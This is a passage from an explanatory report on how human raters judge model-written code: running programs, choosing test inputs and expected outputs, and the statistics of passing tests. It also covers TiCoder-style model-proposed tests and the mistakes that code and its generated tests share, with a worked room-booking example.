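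Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem by looking at intermediate values. In the Run-button group, five of the eight people who started from a suggestion also found it, one by looking at intermediate values and the rest through other checks. The live display spared people the work of deciding what to print, adding print statements, running the program, and starting again for the next suggestion. One participant with a Run button did all this for every suggestion on the dog task and then said, "I forgot which ones looked decent."

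Another participant ran several suggestions for the dog task but could see the output of only one, because the others didn't end with a print statement. An environment could fix this by running every candidate on the same input and showing what each one returns, which would be fairly easy to build and wouldn't need a full live display. This would not have revealed the tie directly, but the suggestions gave different answers on the bigram input, and seeing those answers side by side might have prompted a closer look.

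A live display also has drawbacks. On the dog task, participants who had it spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% for the Run-button group. Ferdowsi and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and participants with the display reported less mental effort and frustration on this task. For raters, less time in the panel may also be a disadvantage, because the older experiments found that reading can catch special cases that few inputs would trigger. The display also needs a complete program and small inputs, and users still have to search through the values. It would be much less practical for a large application.

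### Running two programs before voting

BigCodeArena shows the results of both programs side by side, and visitors can click through a web page, play a game, edit the code and run it again. They can also ask both models for changes before they vote. The site waits until both programs have finished before showing either result, so that visitors don't favour a model merely because it answered sooner. This is a sensible precaution, but it can hide a real difference in how fast the programs run.

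In five months from February 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, from over 500 internet addresses. Visitors were not paid but could use the models for free, and 15 volunteers with programming experience also contributed. About 36% of the requests were for web design and 23% for problem solving, and the rest were for games, scientific computing, creative coding and diagrams. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models using 4,731 votes, after removing conversations with fewer than two turns or in which no code had run.

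The site also recorded clicks and keystrokes in the running web pages and games. In one example, a visitor who had asked for an event planner tested the form by filling in a date, a time, a video link and a placeholder name. After asking for a livelier design, they entered a fuller description and checked that the event appeared in the list.

Making code easy to run gets people to look at its behaviour, but it doesn't make them test it thoroughly. Of 5,557 recorded visitor sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. These times cover only the use of the running program, so visitors may have spent longer reading the code. Thirty seconds is enough to see whether a page loads and its main button works, but leaves little time to try unusual inputs.

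BigCodeArena doesn't compare human votes made with and without execution. Conversations in which no code ran wouldn't make a fair comparison group, because those users may have asked for different things or cared less about the answer.

*CoSQA+* (2024) is a benchmark of search queries paired with code that may or may not answer them. Human annotators who had no test programs labelled 89.1% of the pairs correctly, while an AI agent that wrote and ran tests labelled 93.9% correctly. Three language models scored between 86.3% and 88.3% without running any code, so the tests may well explain the agent's lead. But no group of people ran the tests, and the researchers used test results to establish the right labels, which favours any method that relies on tests.

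### When raters agree on the wrong answer

To check the quality of the votes, Zhuo and colleagues picked 470 of the conversations at random and asked two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, to vote on them. The experts didn't know the original votes, had to run all the code, and had up to ten minutes for each conversation. One agreed with the original votes on 80.4% of the conversations and the other on 86.0%. They agreed with each other on 83.2%.

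Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa is a common way to allow for it. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected from two people who choose independently but use each answer as often as the real raters do, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts' kappas with the original votes were 0.61 and 0.72, which imply that chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. Zhuo and colleagues call this substantial agreement. They attribute most of the disagreements to pairs in which both programs ran but handled inputs, errors or user interaction differently, so an expert's preference depended on how that expert used each program.

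This check shows that the votes are fairly repeatable, but not that they are correct, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for mistakes that raters share. Suppose two raters judge 100 programs, half of them incorrect. Of the 50 incorrect programs, 25 fail on the first input anyone would try, and 25 fail only on an input that neither rater thinks of. Both raters reject the first 25 and approve the other 75 programs. They agree on every program, so their kappa is 1, but they have approved half of the incorrect programs.

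Wang and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 100 pieces of model-written code by reading them. On specific questions, such as whether the code called the right host, the annotators agreed closely with each other and with the automatic check. On whether the code "can run successfully", they still agreed closely with each other, but they matched the automatic result only 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05, and tended to think that code would work when it would not.

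Part of that gap may come from the question's wording, since an annotator could take "run successfully" to mean running without an error, even if the request goes to the wrong service. The annotators also didn't run any code, so the result doesn't show how often raters who can run code make the same mistakes as each other. Those raters could easily share mistakes if they all try the same sample input in the same environment, or if the same missing library makes a correct program fail for all of them. A rating team can find shared mistakes only by comparing some verdicts with evidence from outside the group, such as the results of a reference test suite run in a separately prepared environment.

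## Choosing test inputs and judging the outputs

Running a program tells a rater more when they have picked the input to catch something and already know the right answer for it.

Many people who run model-written code may neither choose test inputs nor judge the outputs. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the tool's output was acceptable. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code and 22.5% mentioned inspecting the code's output. Only 2.8% mentioned unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) or a test suite, and 1.2% mentioned checking the mathematics by hand.

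The category "running the code" meant executing it and checking that no error appeared, and included answers such as "I tested it". One respondent's only criterion was "If it works without bugs or not". In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check. If the original problem was an error message, its disappearance is some evidence that the edit fixed the problem, but the edit might also have changed the results.

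These figures are lower bounds, because respondents may have left out checks they made. Someone who wrote "I ran it" could also have compared the output with what they expected, and 28.7% of the same people said they regularly used unit tests in their programming. They were also judging code for their own research, which differs from rating. Still, the answers suggest that a rater without further instructions may well treat an error-free run as a check. A few respondents did better. One made two small data files "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on those.

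### A procedure for choosing tests

Even a small program can have too many paths through its code for anyone to test them all. *The Art of Software Testing*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, describes one with about 100 trillion paths. At five minutes per path, testing them all would take about a billion years.

A rater with ten minutes can restate the specification, list the classes of input and the boundaries between them, write down the expected output for each test, run the tests, and then vary whichever input came closest to failing. Suppose someone asks for a function that takes a day's room bookings, each with a start and end hour, and returns the number of rooms needed. A model writes this:

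```python
def rooms_needed(bookings):
    changes = []
    for start, end in bookings:
        changes.append((start, 1))
        changes.append((end, -1))
    changes.sort(key=lambda change: change[0])
    in_use = most = 0
    for _, change in changes:
        in_use += change
        most = max(most, in_use)
    return most
```

The program lists every booking's start and end times, sorts them, and keeps a running count of the rooms in use.

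The number of rooms needed is the largest number of bookings in progress at once. Putting it this way raises the question of whether a meeting that starts at 10 can use the room of one that ends at 10, which the request doesn't answer. Most people would say it can. The rater should settle this before running anything, because a rater who has just seen an unexpected 2 can easily think of a reason why it might be right.

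Functional testers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups in which one member can stand for the rest. Here the classes include an empty list, a single booking, bookings with a gap between them, and bookings that overlap. Boundary values are inputs at the edge of a class, where programmers often make off-by-one mistakes such as writing `<` instead of `<=`. Two bookings that just touch are on the boundary between separate and overlapping. *DSpec2Test* (2026), which describes a tool for generating tests from formal specifications, has a useful default for lists, which is to try lengths of zero, one and more than one.

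The rater then writes down the expected outputs. O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, an extract from a standard textbook, warns that testers who skip this step will probably accept a plausible wrong result, because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see".

| What the test tries | Bookings | Expected | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bookings | `[]` | 0 | 0 |
| One booking | `[(9, 10)]` | 1 | 1 |
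| A gap between two bookings | `[(9, 10), (11, 12)]` | 1 | 1 |
| Two overlapping bookings | `[(9, 11), (10, 12)]` | 2 | 2 |
| One ends as the next starts | `[(9, 10), (10, 11)]` | 1 | 1 |
| The same two, later one first | `[(10, 11), (9, 10)]` | 1 | 2 |

The program passes the first five tests. The fifth came closest to failing, because one booking ends at 10 o'clock as another starts, and the answer depends on which event the program counts first. So the rater reuses that input but lists the later booking first. This describes the same day, but the program now returns 2. It sorts events by time alone, and Python leaves tied items in their original order, so the program counts the later booking's start before the earlier booking's end.

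Deciding which input came closest to failing takes some judgement. Good candidates include ties, values exactly at a limit, and any input whose output the rater had to check twice. Reading the code also helps, because a rater who notices that the sort compares only times can immediately test items with the same time.

### How far classes, boundaries and coverage help

Two careful raters can divide the same inputs into different classes. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) reports that testers have no clear and objective method for finding classes or the boundaries between them, and that experiments have not clearly shown how well tests based on them work. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) reports that early studies questioned whether boundary values beat random inputs, but that later studies found they could expose more faults than either random inputs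 or ordinary members of each class.

A rater testing the booking program could easily include touching bookings but never think about the order in which bookings are listed, which the request doesn't mention. The tool in *DSpec2Test* sets one variable at a time to a boundary value and leaves the others free. A rater who does the same can more easily tell which change caused a failure, but may miss a fault that needs two conditions together, such as the one in the booking program, which appears only when two bookings touch and the later one is listed first.

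Running the program on the single booking `[(9, 10)]` executes every line, so full coverage is no evidence that the program handles ties. Low coverage is more useful, because a line that no test has reached often handles a class of input that the rater forgot to list.

### Checking outputs without working out each answer

Raters can work out the right outputs by hand for only a few small tests, and sometimes for none. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes software that applies medical rules to data. The testers couldn't tell whether a rule should pass, fail, give a warning or not apply for a randomly generated input. Their suggestions included comparing the output with that of a second implementation, and checking relations that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls such methods partial test oracles. A test oracle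 is any means of deciding whether an output is right, and a partial one works only in some cases.

For a small program, the second implementation can be slow and simple:

```python
def rooms_needed_slow(bookings):
    return max(sum(start <= hour < end for start, end in bookings)
               for hour in range(24))
```

This version counts the bookings in progress during each hour of the day and returns the largest count. It handles only whole hours, but a rater can quickly see that it meets the restated specification. The computer can then generate random lists of bookings, run both functions on each list, and print any list for which their results differ.

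Random inputs from a narrower range expose the fault more often because more booking times coincide. If the rater draws two bookings at random from the whole day, 2.6% of the lists expose the fault, and this rises to 11% if all bookings start and end between 9 and 12. Small random inputs are also easier to check by hand when the two programs disagree. The rater has to check them because a disagreement shows only that one of the programs is wrong. If the rater misread the request, the slow version will contain the same misreading.

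A rater can also test properties, which are statements that must hold for every input. Reordering the bookings should never change the number of rooms. Adding a booking should never lower that number or raise it by more than one. Moving every booking an hour later should not change it either, as long as they all still fit in the day. The rater can run these checks without knowing the right answer for any list. The reordering check would catch the fault even if the rater were unsure whether touching bookings can share a room, since no reading of the request allows the answer to depend on the order of the list. Some of the surveyed researchers checked a property without calling it one, for example by looking for asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric.

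However, properties can be too weak. A program that returned only the number of bookings would satisfy all of the ones above. Properties can also be wrong, which people find hard to notice. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a property written by a language model. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct properties, but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

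The biggest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect property compared the result with a list that could still contain repeats, so for `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` it required `[1, 1]` instead of `[1]`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this property identified it as incorrect. Raters who write their own properties may understand them better, but testing a property on worked examples, including one with repeated elements, is still worthwhile before rejecting a program for violating it.

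### What passing tests is worth

Suppose a wrong program gives wrong outputs on a fraction *f* of the inputs that a rater would choose. It passes one test with probability 1 − *f*. If the tests are independent, it passes *k* of them with probability

(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) gives the probability that a program passes *n* tests in a row as (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the constant chance of failure on each test. For three tests, this probability is 12.5% when *f* is 50% and 72.9% when *f* is 10%.

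The rater wants to know something slightly different, which is how likely a program is to be correct once it has passed. Imagine 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, each of the wrong ones failing on half the inputs. All the correct programs pass three tests, along with 12.5 wrong ones on average, so 100 of the 112.5 programs that pass, or 89%, are correct. If the wrong programs fail on only a tenth of the inputs, 72.9 of them pass, and the share of correct programs is just 58%. In general, if a share *p* of programs is correct to begin with, the chance that one is correct after passing is

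*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ᵏ).

| Tests passed | Wrong program survives, *f* = 50% | Chance correct, from even odds | Wrong program survives, *f* = 10% | Chance correct, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 89% | 72.9% | 58% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97% | 59.0% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 34.9% | 74% |

A few tests are therefore likely to catch a program that often fails, but likely to miss one that rarely does. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) applies the same arithmetic to a fault that appears in 10% of runs. It takes 44 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing that fault at least once. At two minutes per test, a rater would need almost an hour and a half. Random testing against a slow solution is attractive because a computer can run a hundred tests almost instantly. The booking program has a 93% chance of passing three random lists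 from the whole day, but only about a 7.5% chance of passing a hundred.

The starting odds matter as well. If only a fifth of the programs are correct to begin with, a program that passes three tests at *f* = 10% has about a 26% chance of being correct. Bertolino and Strigini criticise earlier work for overlooking this and using 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ as a level of confidence that a program has no faults, when the expression gives the chance that the tests would have caught a wrong program.

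The formula also holds only if the rater notices every wrong output. If raters notice only 70% of them, as in the NASA experiment, a program that fails on half the inputs passes three tests 27% of the time instead of 12.5%.

Wrong programs also differ in *f*. Suppose half of them fail on 50% of inputs and half on 2%. Then 53% of wrong programs survive three tests, not the 41% that the formula gives for the average *f* of 26%. Nearly nine tenths of the survivors are programs that fail on 2% of inputs. Bertolino and Strigini describe a similar effect in debugging, where testers tend to remove the most frequently seen faults first and then need a different kind of input to find the rest. A rater whose ordinary tests all pass should likewise try a different kind of input. This matters more if training has favoured programs that pass on the inputs raters usually choose.

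A fault with a low *f* for the rater can still matter to users. Someone whose calendar lists the latest booking first could run into the booking program's fault on many days with back-to-back meetings.

### Similar tests

Raters can easily break the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose a rater tries three lists of bookings: 9–10 and 10–11; 13–14 and 14–15; and 9–12 and 12–13. All three put the earlier booking first, so a program that handles the first list correctly will almost certainly handle the other two. The program has passed three tests, but the rater has learned about as much as from one. If all the rater's tests are this similar, a wrong program with *f* = 50% survives half the time, and the chance that a surviving program is correct is 67%, not 89%.

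Deliberately varied tests can catch a fault more often than the formula predicts. Suppose the inputs fall into four equally common classes and a program fails on every input in one of them. Four random inputs would all miss that class 32% of the time, but testing one input from each class would always catch the fault. The advantage disappears if the failures are spread evenly across the classes.

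*STADS* (2018) summarises experiments that found little practical advantage in taking test inputs from every class. Duran and Ntafos found this only slightly better than choosing inputs at random, and Hamlet and Taylor got similar results when they varied the conditions. Weyuker and Jeng then showed that how well testing by class works depends on how often the program fails within each class. All of these comparisons were with truly random inputs. The inputs a rater thinks up are probably less varied, so a list of classes may help a rater more than the experiments suggest.

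Raters can also avoid near-copies by picking each new input to be unlike the ones that have already passed. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes methods that do this automatically, for instance by making a candidate input more likely to be selected the further it is from earlier passing tests. A rater can do roughly the same by hand, such as by testing a short list in time order and then a longer one out of order. The rater can still vary the input that came closest to failing, as long as the first few tests are spread out and the variation changes something that could matter to the program.

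### When the expected output is wrong

A correct program fails a test whenever the rater has written down the wrong expected output. If the rater does this on 10% of tests, the chance of at least one mistake in three tests is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A rater who rejects any program that fails a test would therefore reject about 27% of correct programs.

Ten per cent may be optimistic for difficult code. In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi and Micskei (2017) gave 54 graduate students 15 automatically generated tests each. Each test recorded what a piece of library code did, and the students had to decide whether that behaviour was correct. They could run and debug the code, and took about two minutes per test. The median student misjudged 25% of the tests that recorded correct behaviour and 33% of those that recorded a fault, and only two students judged all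 15 correctly.

One test gave a function the number 171. The documentation warned that numbers above 170 would overflow, so the students probably expected an error, but the correct result was infinity. Mistakes like this are less likely when the rater chooses the inputs and keeps them small. Choosing an input is usually easier than working out the correct output, at least for language models. *Nexus* (2025) examined faulty tests written by GPT-4.1-nano and found that about 80% or more of the errors in each set of exercises were in the expected output.

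The remedy is to recheck failures before rejecting a program, preferably by working out the answer again from the request without looking at the program's output. Suppose this corrects four out of five of the rater's mistakes, so that 2% of tests still have a wrong expected output. Three tests then reject 6% of correct programs, down from 27%. If half of all programs are wrong, and the wrong ones fail on 10% of inputs, rechecking also raises the share of rejected programs that are really wrong from 63% to 84%, provided that the rater never dismisses a real failure.

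A rater who rechecks only failed tests will miss any mistake they share with the program, because the test passes. For example, the program might treat a room as occupied at 10 when a meeting ends at 10, and the rater might expect the same, although the person who asked wanted to reuse the room immediately. A second person who works out a few expected outputs from the request alone, without seeing the program or the first rater's answers, is more likely to catch this than the first rater is by running more tests.

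## Letting a model propose tests for the rater to check

Raters spend much of their time thinking of varied tests and working out the expected outputs. A language model can write dozens of tests in seconds, so several systems let the model propose tests and have the person decide only whether each one matches the request. Judging a single input this way is usually easier than judging whether a whole program is correct. The main danger is that the program, the proposed test and the person's judgment may all contain the same mistake.

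### How TiCoder chooses a question

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder. The user asks for a function in ordinary language, and then:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. It writes the tests from the request, with an empty function in place of a program.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
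3. It shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user says whether the test matches what they want. They can also answer "undefined" if the function shouldn't have to handle that input.
5. TiCoder discards every candidate that contradicts the answer, then asks about another test, up to a set number of questions.
6. It returns the approved tests and the remaining candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests each one passes.

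To find the most even split, TiCoder gives each test a score:

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing).

The score is 1 when half the candidates pass and 0 when all of them pass or all of them fail. An even split is useful because either answer from the user removes half the candidates.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates TiCoder with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. Suppose a model writes the five candidates below, where `a` and `b` are the lists, and proposes three tests.

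| Candidate | `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` | `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` | `[1,2,2]` and `[2,3]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `sorted(set(a) & set(b))` | `[2,3]` | `[2]` | `[2]` |
| B: `[x for x in a if x in b]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` | `[2,2]` |
| C: `list(dict.fromkeys(x for x in a if x in b))` | `[2,3]` | `[2]` | `[2]` |
| D: `[x for x in b if x in a]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` | `[2]` |
| E: `sorted((Counter(a) & Counter(b)).elements())` | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` | `[2]` |
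| **Output in the proposed test** | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` | `[2,2]` |
| **Passing, failing** | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Score** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The first test looks sensible, but every candidate passes it, so the user's answer would remove none of them. TiCoder shows the user the second test instead. A user who doesn't want repeats rejects it, which removes B, D and E. The test is useful even though its proposed output is wrong for this user.

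A and C differ only in the order of their results. A test on `[3,1]` and `[1,3]` would separate them with a score of 1, but a user who doesn't care about order has no good answer. Either accepting or rejecting the test would discard an acceptable program, so "undefined" is the safest reply, although TiCoder intends that reply for something else.

The score also ignores candidates that crash. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' examples, a test gave an empty list to the function `zero_count`. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of any test for that function. But the reference program crashed too, so the right answer was "undefined" and no candidate was removed.

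Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, instead measure the share of candidates that a question is sure to remove, whatever the answer:

1 − (size of the largest group) / (number of candidates).

Each group contains the candidates that agree with one possible answer. For yes-or-no questions without crashes, this measure ranks tests in the same order as TiCoder's score. The second test above gets 1 − 3/5, or 40%. The measure also works with more than two answers. For example, treating a crash as a third answer would give the empty-list test only 1 − 61/80, or 24%.

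Barnaby and colleagues use this measure to write multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? They report that users answered these questions 38% more accurately than questions from earlier methods.

### The TiCoder user study

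Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, some from industry and some PhD students. Each participant did three tasks, with up to 15 minutes for each. Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5, and participants had to say which, if any, was correct.

Participants used a different version of the assistant for each task. One version showed all five candidates immediately. In another, participants accepted or rejected two proposed tests before seeing the remaining candidates. The last version hid the tests' outputs and had participants supply them.

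| Average | No proposed tests | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct selections | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time per task (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Accepting or rejecting tests significantly improved selection (*p* = 0.001), but supplying outputs did not. Both versions significantly reduced mental load, and neither significantly affected time or confidence. These averages come from small numbers of selections. They are consistent with 6 correct selections out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, although the design called for equal groups.

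Participants could run the candidates in all three versions, so the study measures what proposed tests add for people who can already run code. The tests also shortened the list, since participants who answered correctly saw only three or four candidates. If the people without tests had spread their wrong choices evenly over the four faulty programs, removing one or two of those programs and reallocating their votes in proportion would raise the share choosing correctly from 0.40 to 0.47 or 0.57. The shorter list therefore probably explains only part of the improvement, unless the tests removed the faulty programs people were most likely to choose. The researchers had picked tests that caught one or two candidates, and a model's tests won't always do that.

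The mistakes people made without proposed tests suggest why the tests helped. In one task, the program had to check whether a string consisted of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Three people without proposed tests chose a faulty program. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote their own tests but didn't find an input that exposed the fault. On another task, two people ran only the programs they already thought were promising.

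The third task asked for the smallest missing number in a sorted list of integers, starting from 0. One proposed test said that the answer for `[1,2,4,6]` was 0, and everyone who saw that output accepted it. When the assistant hid the output, half the participants wrote 0 and half wrote 3. The correct answer is 0, because it is missing from the list and smaller than 3, but the gap at 3 is easy to see. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it.

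Participants did not accept every wrong test, however. On the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong. One test expected `"Hello_world"` to count as valid despite its capital letter, and everyone asked to accept or reject it rejected it. The request plainly rules out a capital letter, whereas "starting from 0" is easier to overlook.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran much larger simulations in which a reference program answered every question correctly. On a set of basic Python exercises, GPT-4-32k's first candidate was correct 67.1% of the time. Having the reference program accept or reject one test raised this to 81.6%, and having it supply one output raised it to 84.8%. After five questions the figures were 83.7% and 85.8%, so most of the gain came from the first question. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound for real users. Supplying outputs worked better in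 the simulations because it can rule out more candidates, but people in the user study made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs themselves.

### Choosing between results on small examples

Someone who can't read a program may still recognise the right result. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) tested this with database queries. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote many queries for each request. The researchers grouped queries that behaved alike and kept up to 16 groups.

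A search program then generated random databases, looked for one that distinguished well between the likely candidates, and deleted records from it until no more than 30 remained. The annotator saw the request, the small database, up to six different results in random order, and a "none of the above" option.

One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names on both lists. Even an expert could miss this mistake when reading the query, but it becomes obvious with a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The query returns "Alice" although neither student owns both.

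Eleven university students with no computer science degree and no experience with the query language labelled 240 requests. An average of 2.5 students worked on each request, and each student answered 1.84 questions about it on average. The databases had about eight records on average.

| Share of requests with the correct query | All | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
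| Codex's first choice | 59% | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| Non-programmers choosing results | 75% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% |
| Original labels by database experts | 75% | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% |

The non-programmers matched the experts overall, but they had Codex's candidates to choose from, which the experts did not. The candidates also limited the non-programmers, because they included a correct query for only 88% of requests. In a separate simulation with a different answer key and an annotator who never made mistakes, accuracy rose from 72% to 91%.

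Two of the researchers used the same system to create the answer key for the human study, and corrected 61 of the 240 expert labels. They kept the original label whenever a request was ambiguous, and the original dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. Even so, people who choose results on small databases may tend to agree with an answer key that other people made the same way.

### One wrong answer

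A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. If a TiCoder user misjudges one test, the system therefore discards all the correct programs. A rater who then picks one of the remaining programs produces a false positive. A rater who says that none is correct is right about the remaining programs, but has unknowingly rejected a correct program.

As with wrong expected outputs, the risk grows with each question. The non-programmers in Zhong and colleagues' study chose the right result 72% of the time. At that accuracy, if mistakes are independent, a correct program would pass two questions 52% of the time and three questions 37% of the time.

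Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by lowering a program's weight after an unfavourable answer and keeping it in the running. They update the weights with Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of this answer if the program is correct.

Suppose program A starts with a 60% probability of being correct and program B with 40%, they give different results, and annotators pick the right one of the two 85% of the time. If A is correct but the first annotator picks B's result, A's probability falls to 21%. A correct answer from a second annotator brings it back to 60%, and another correct answer raises it to 89%. TiCoder would have discarded A after the first annotator's mistake.

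Some annotators are more reliable than others, so the researchers estimated each person's error rate. Without an answer key for this step, they relied on how often the person agreed with the other annotators and with Codex. This works if people make different mistakes. If an annotator and Codex misread requests in the same way, the method counts that agreement as a sign of reliability.

It also helps to let people decline to answer. Zhong and colleagues' annotators complained that some requests were vague, such as one to count Kyle's friends when the database contained two students named Kyle. Some annotators spent a long time guessing what the requests meant. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let people skip a test.

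### A plausible answer on the screen

Showing people an output saves them the work of producing it, but may also persuade them to accept a wrong one. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers missed about half of the incorrect model-written properties. Their confidence was about the same, around 4 out of 5, whether or not the property was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

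The programmers spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect properties they accepted and 123 seconds on those they rejected. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, since people may slow down once they notice something odd. In a follow-up, ten people thought aloud, and those who judged a property incorrect had usually worked through an input on which it failed. Asking raters to look for such an input before they accept a test may therefore be more useful than asking them to be careful.

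Explaining the properties in comments is not a dependable remedy either, as it brought no overall improvement. Accuracy was 54% when a comment left out part of what the property required and 63% when there was no comment, though the researchers present this comparison as anecdotal. Confidence was significantly higher with the incomplete comments.

People probably accept fewer wrong answers from TiCoder, because a single input and output is easier to check than a general property. Zhong and colleagues' format may reduce the risk further because it presents several results without marking one as the model's answer. If the people with the missing-number task had seen 0 and 3 side by side, some might have reread the words "starting from 0". But no study here compares the two formats on the same tests.

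### Mistakes that the code and the test share

If a model misunderstands a request when it writes the program, it may misunderstand it again when it writes the test. The program then passes, and the result looks to the rater like independent confirmation that the program is correct.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured one source of this problem. They asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write ten programs for each exercise in three standard Python collections. For each exercise, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, if it ran without crashing and failed at most half of them. They then had each model write tests for these programs.

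Given only the task description, the model wrote tests that detected about 25% of the faults. Tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14%. The gap appeared with all five models. Putting the program and the description together in a fresh conversation also lowered detection, by 13 percentage points on average. Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or verify its tests didn't solve the problem.

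Low coverage doesn't explain the gap, since average line coverage was above 95% for the tests written after the program. Tests written from the description often reached fewer of the faults but detected more of them. This suggests that the other tests often used an input that exposed the fault but expected the wrong output, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected outputs directly. A generated test's input may be more useful to a rater than its expected output, which fits the finding in *Nexus* that most errors in faulty tests are in the expected output.

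TiCoder already writes its tests without showing the model a candidate program. But in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, even tests written this way missed three quarters of the faults, so a program can pass a model's tests and still be wrong. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to find, and the tests would probably miss a smaller share of the faults in ordinary programs.

Estimates of how often generated tests are wrong vary widely. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 generated tests and found that 623, or 4.4%, failed because their expectations conflicted with the reference program. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of generated tests failed on average, and suggested that incorrect expected outputs were the main reason. The two studies used different code and methods, so a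 rating team can't assume that either rate applies to its own tests.

Judging generated tests by whether they pass doesn't solve this, because it rewards tests that share the program's mistake (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 2026).

Wrong tests can also count against correct programs. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models repair their own programs using tests the models had written. This worked poorly on basic exercises because the test results were often wrong about whether a program was correct. The models did better when they saw only the intermediate values from a run, without the expected output. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the size of the problem may have changed.

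Some shared mistakes come from what the request leaves out. For *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed requirements from the descriptions of 49 programming problems and wrote hidden tests for those requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed over 92% of the visible tests, but violated the unstated requirements in 54.5% and 63.5% of problems, respectively. The pattern was similar for both models, so having a second model write the tests may not help much.

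If every candidate makes the same guess about a missing requirement, they all behave alike on that point, so every test of it scores 0 and TiCoder has no basis for asking about it. The rater has to notice from the request that something is missing. When tests are chosen only by disagreement between programs, the rater therefore also needs to pick a few inputs independently.

### Using proposed tests in a rating task

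A rater comparing two programs could use much the same method. A model would write test inputs based on the request without seeing either program, the environment would run both programs on them, and the rater would see the inputs on which the results differ. The results should appear in random order, and the rater should be able to answer "neither" or "the request doesn't say". The rater would judge the results before learning which program produced which.

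Raters would also need to interpret an ambiguous request the same way for every program. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a design that finds inputs on which two programs behave differently, has a person choose the behaviour they want, and stores the choice for later tasks. A rating team could store choices this way, so that one rater doesn't reject repeated elements while another accepts them. A second person would need to check each stored choice, since a mistake would affect every later verdict based on it.

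Raters still need to read the code when a model proposes tests. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, compared automatic ways of choosing among 26 attempts at fixing real software problems. Choosing by generated tests solved 43.7% of the problems, choosing with a model that judged each attempt without running anything solved 42.8%, and combining the two solved 51.0%. No human raters took part, but the result is consistent with the older experiments in which reading and testing found different faults.

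## Faults that a successful run does not reveal

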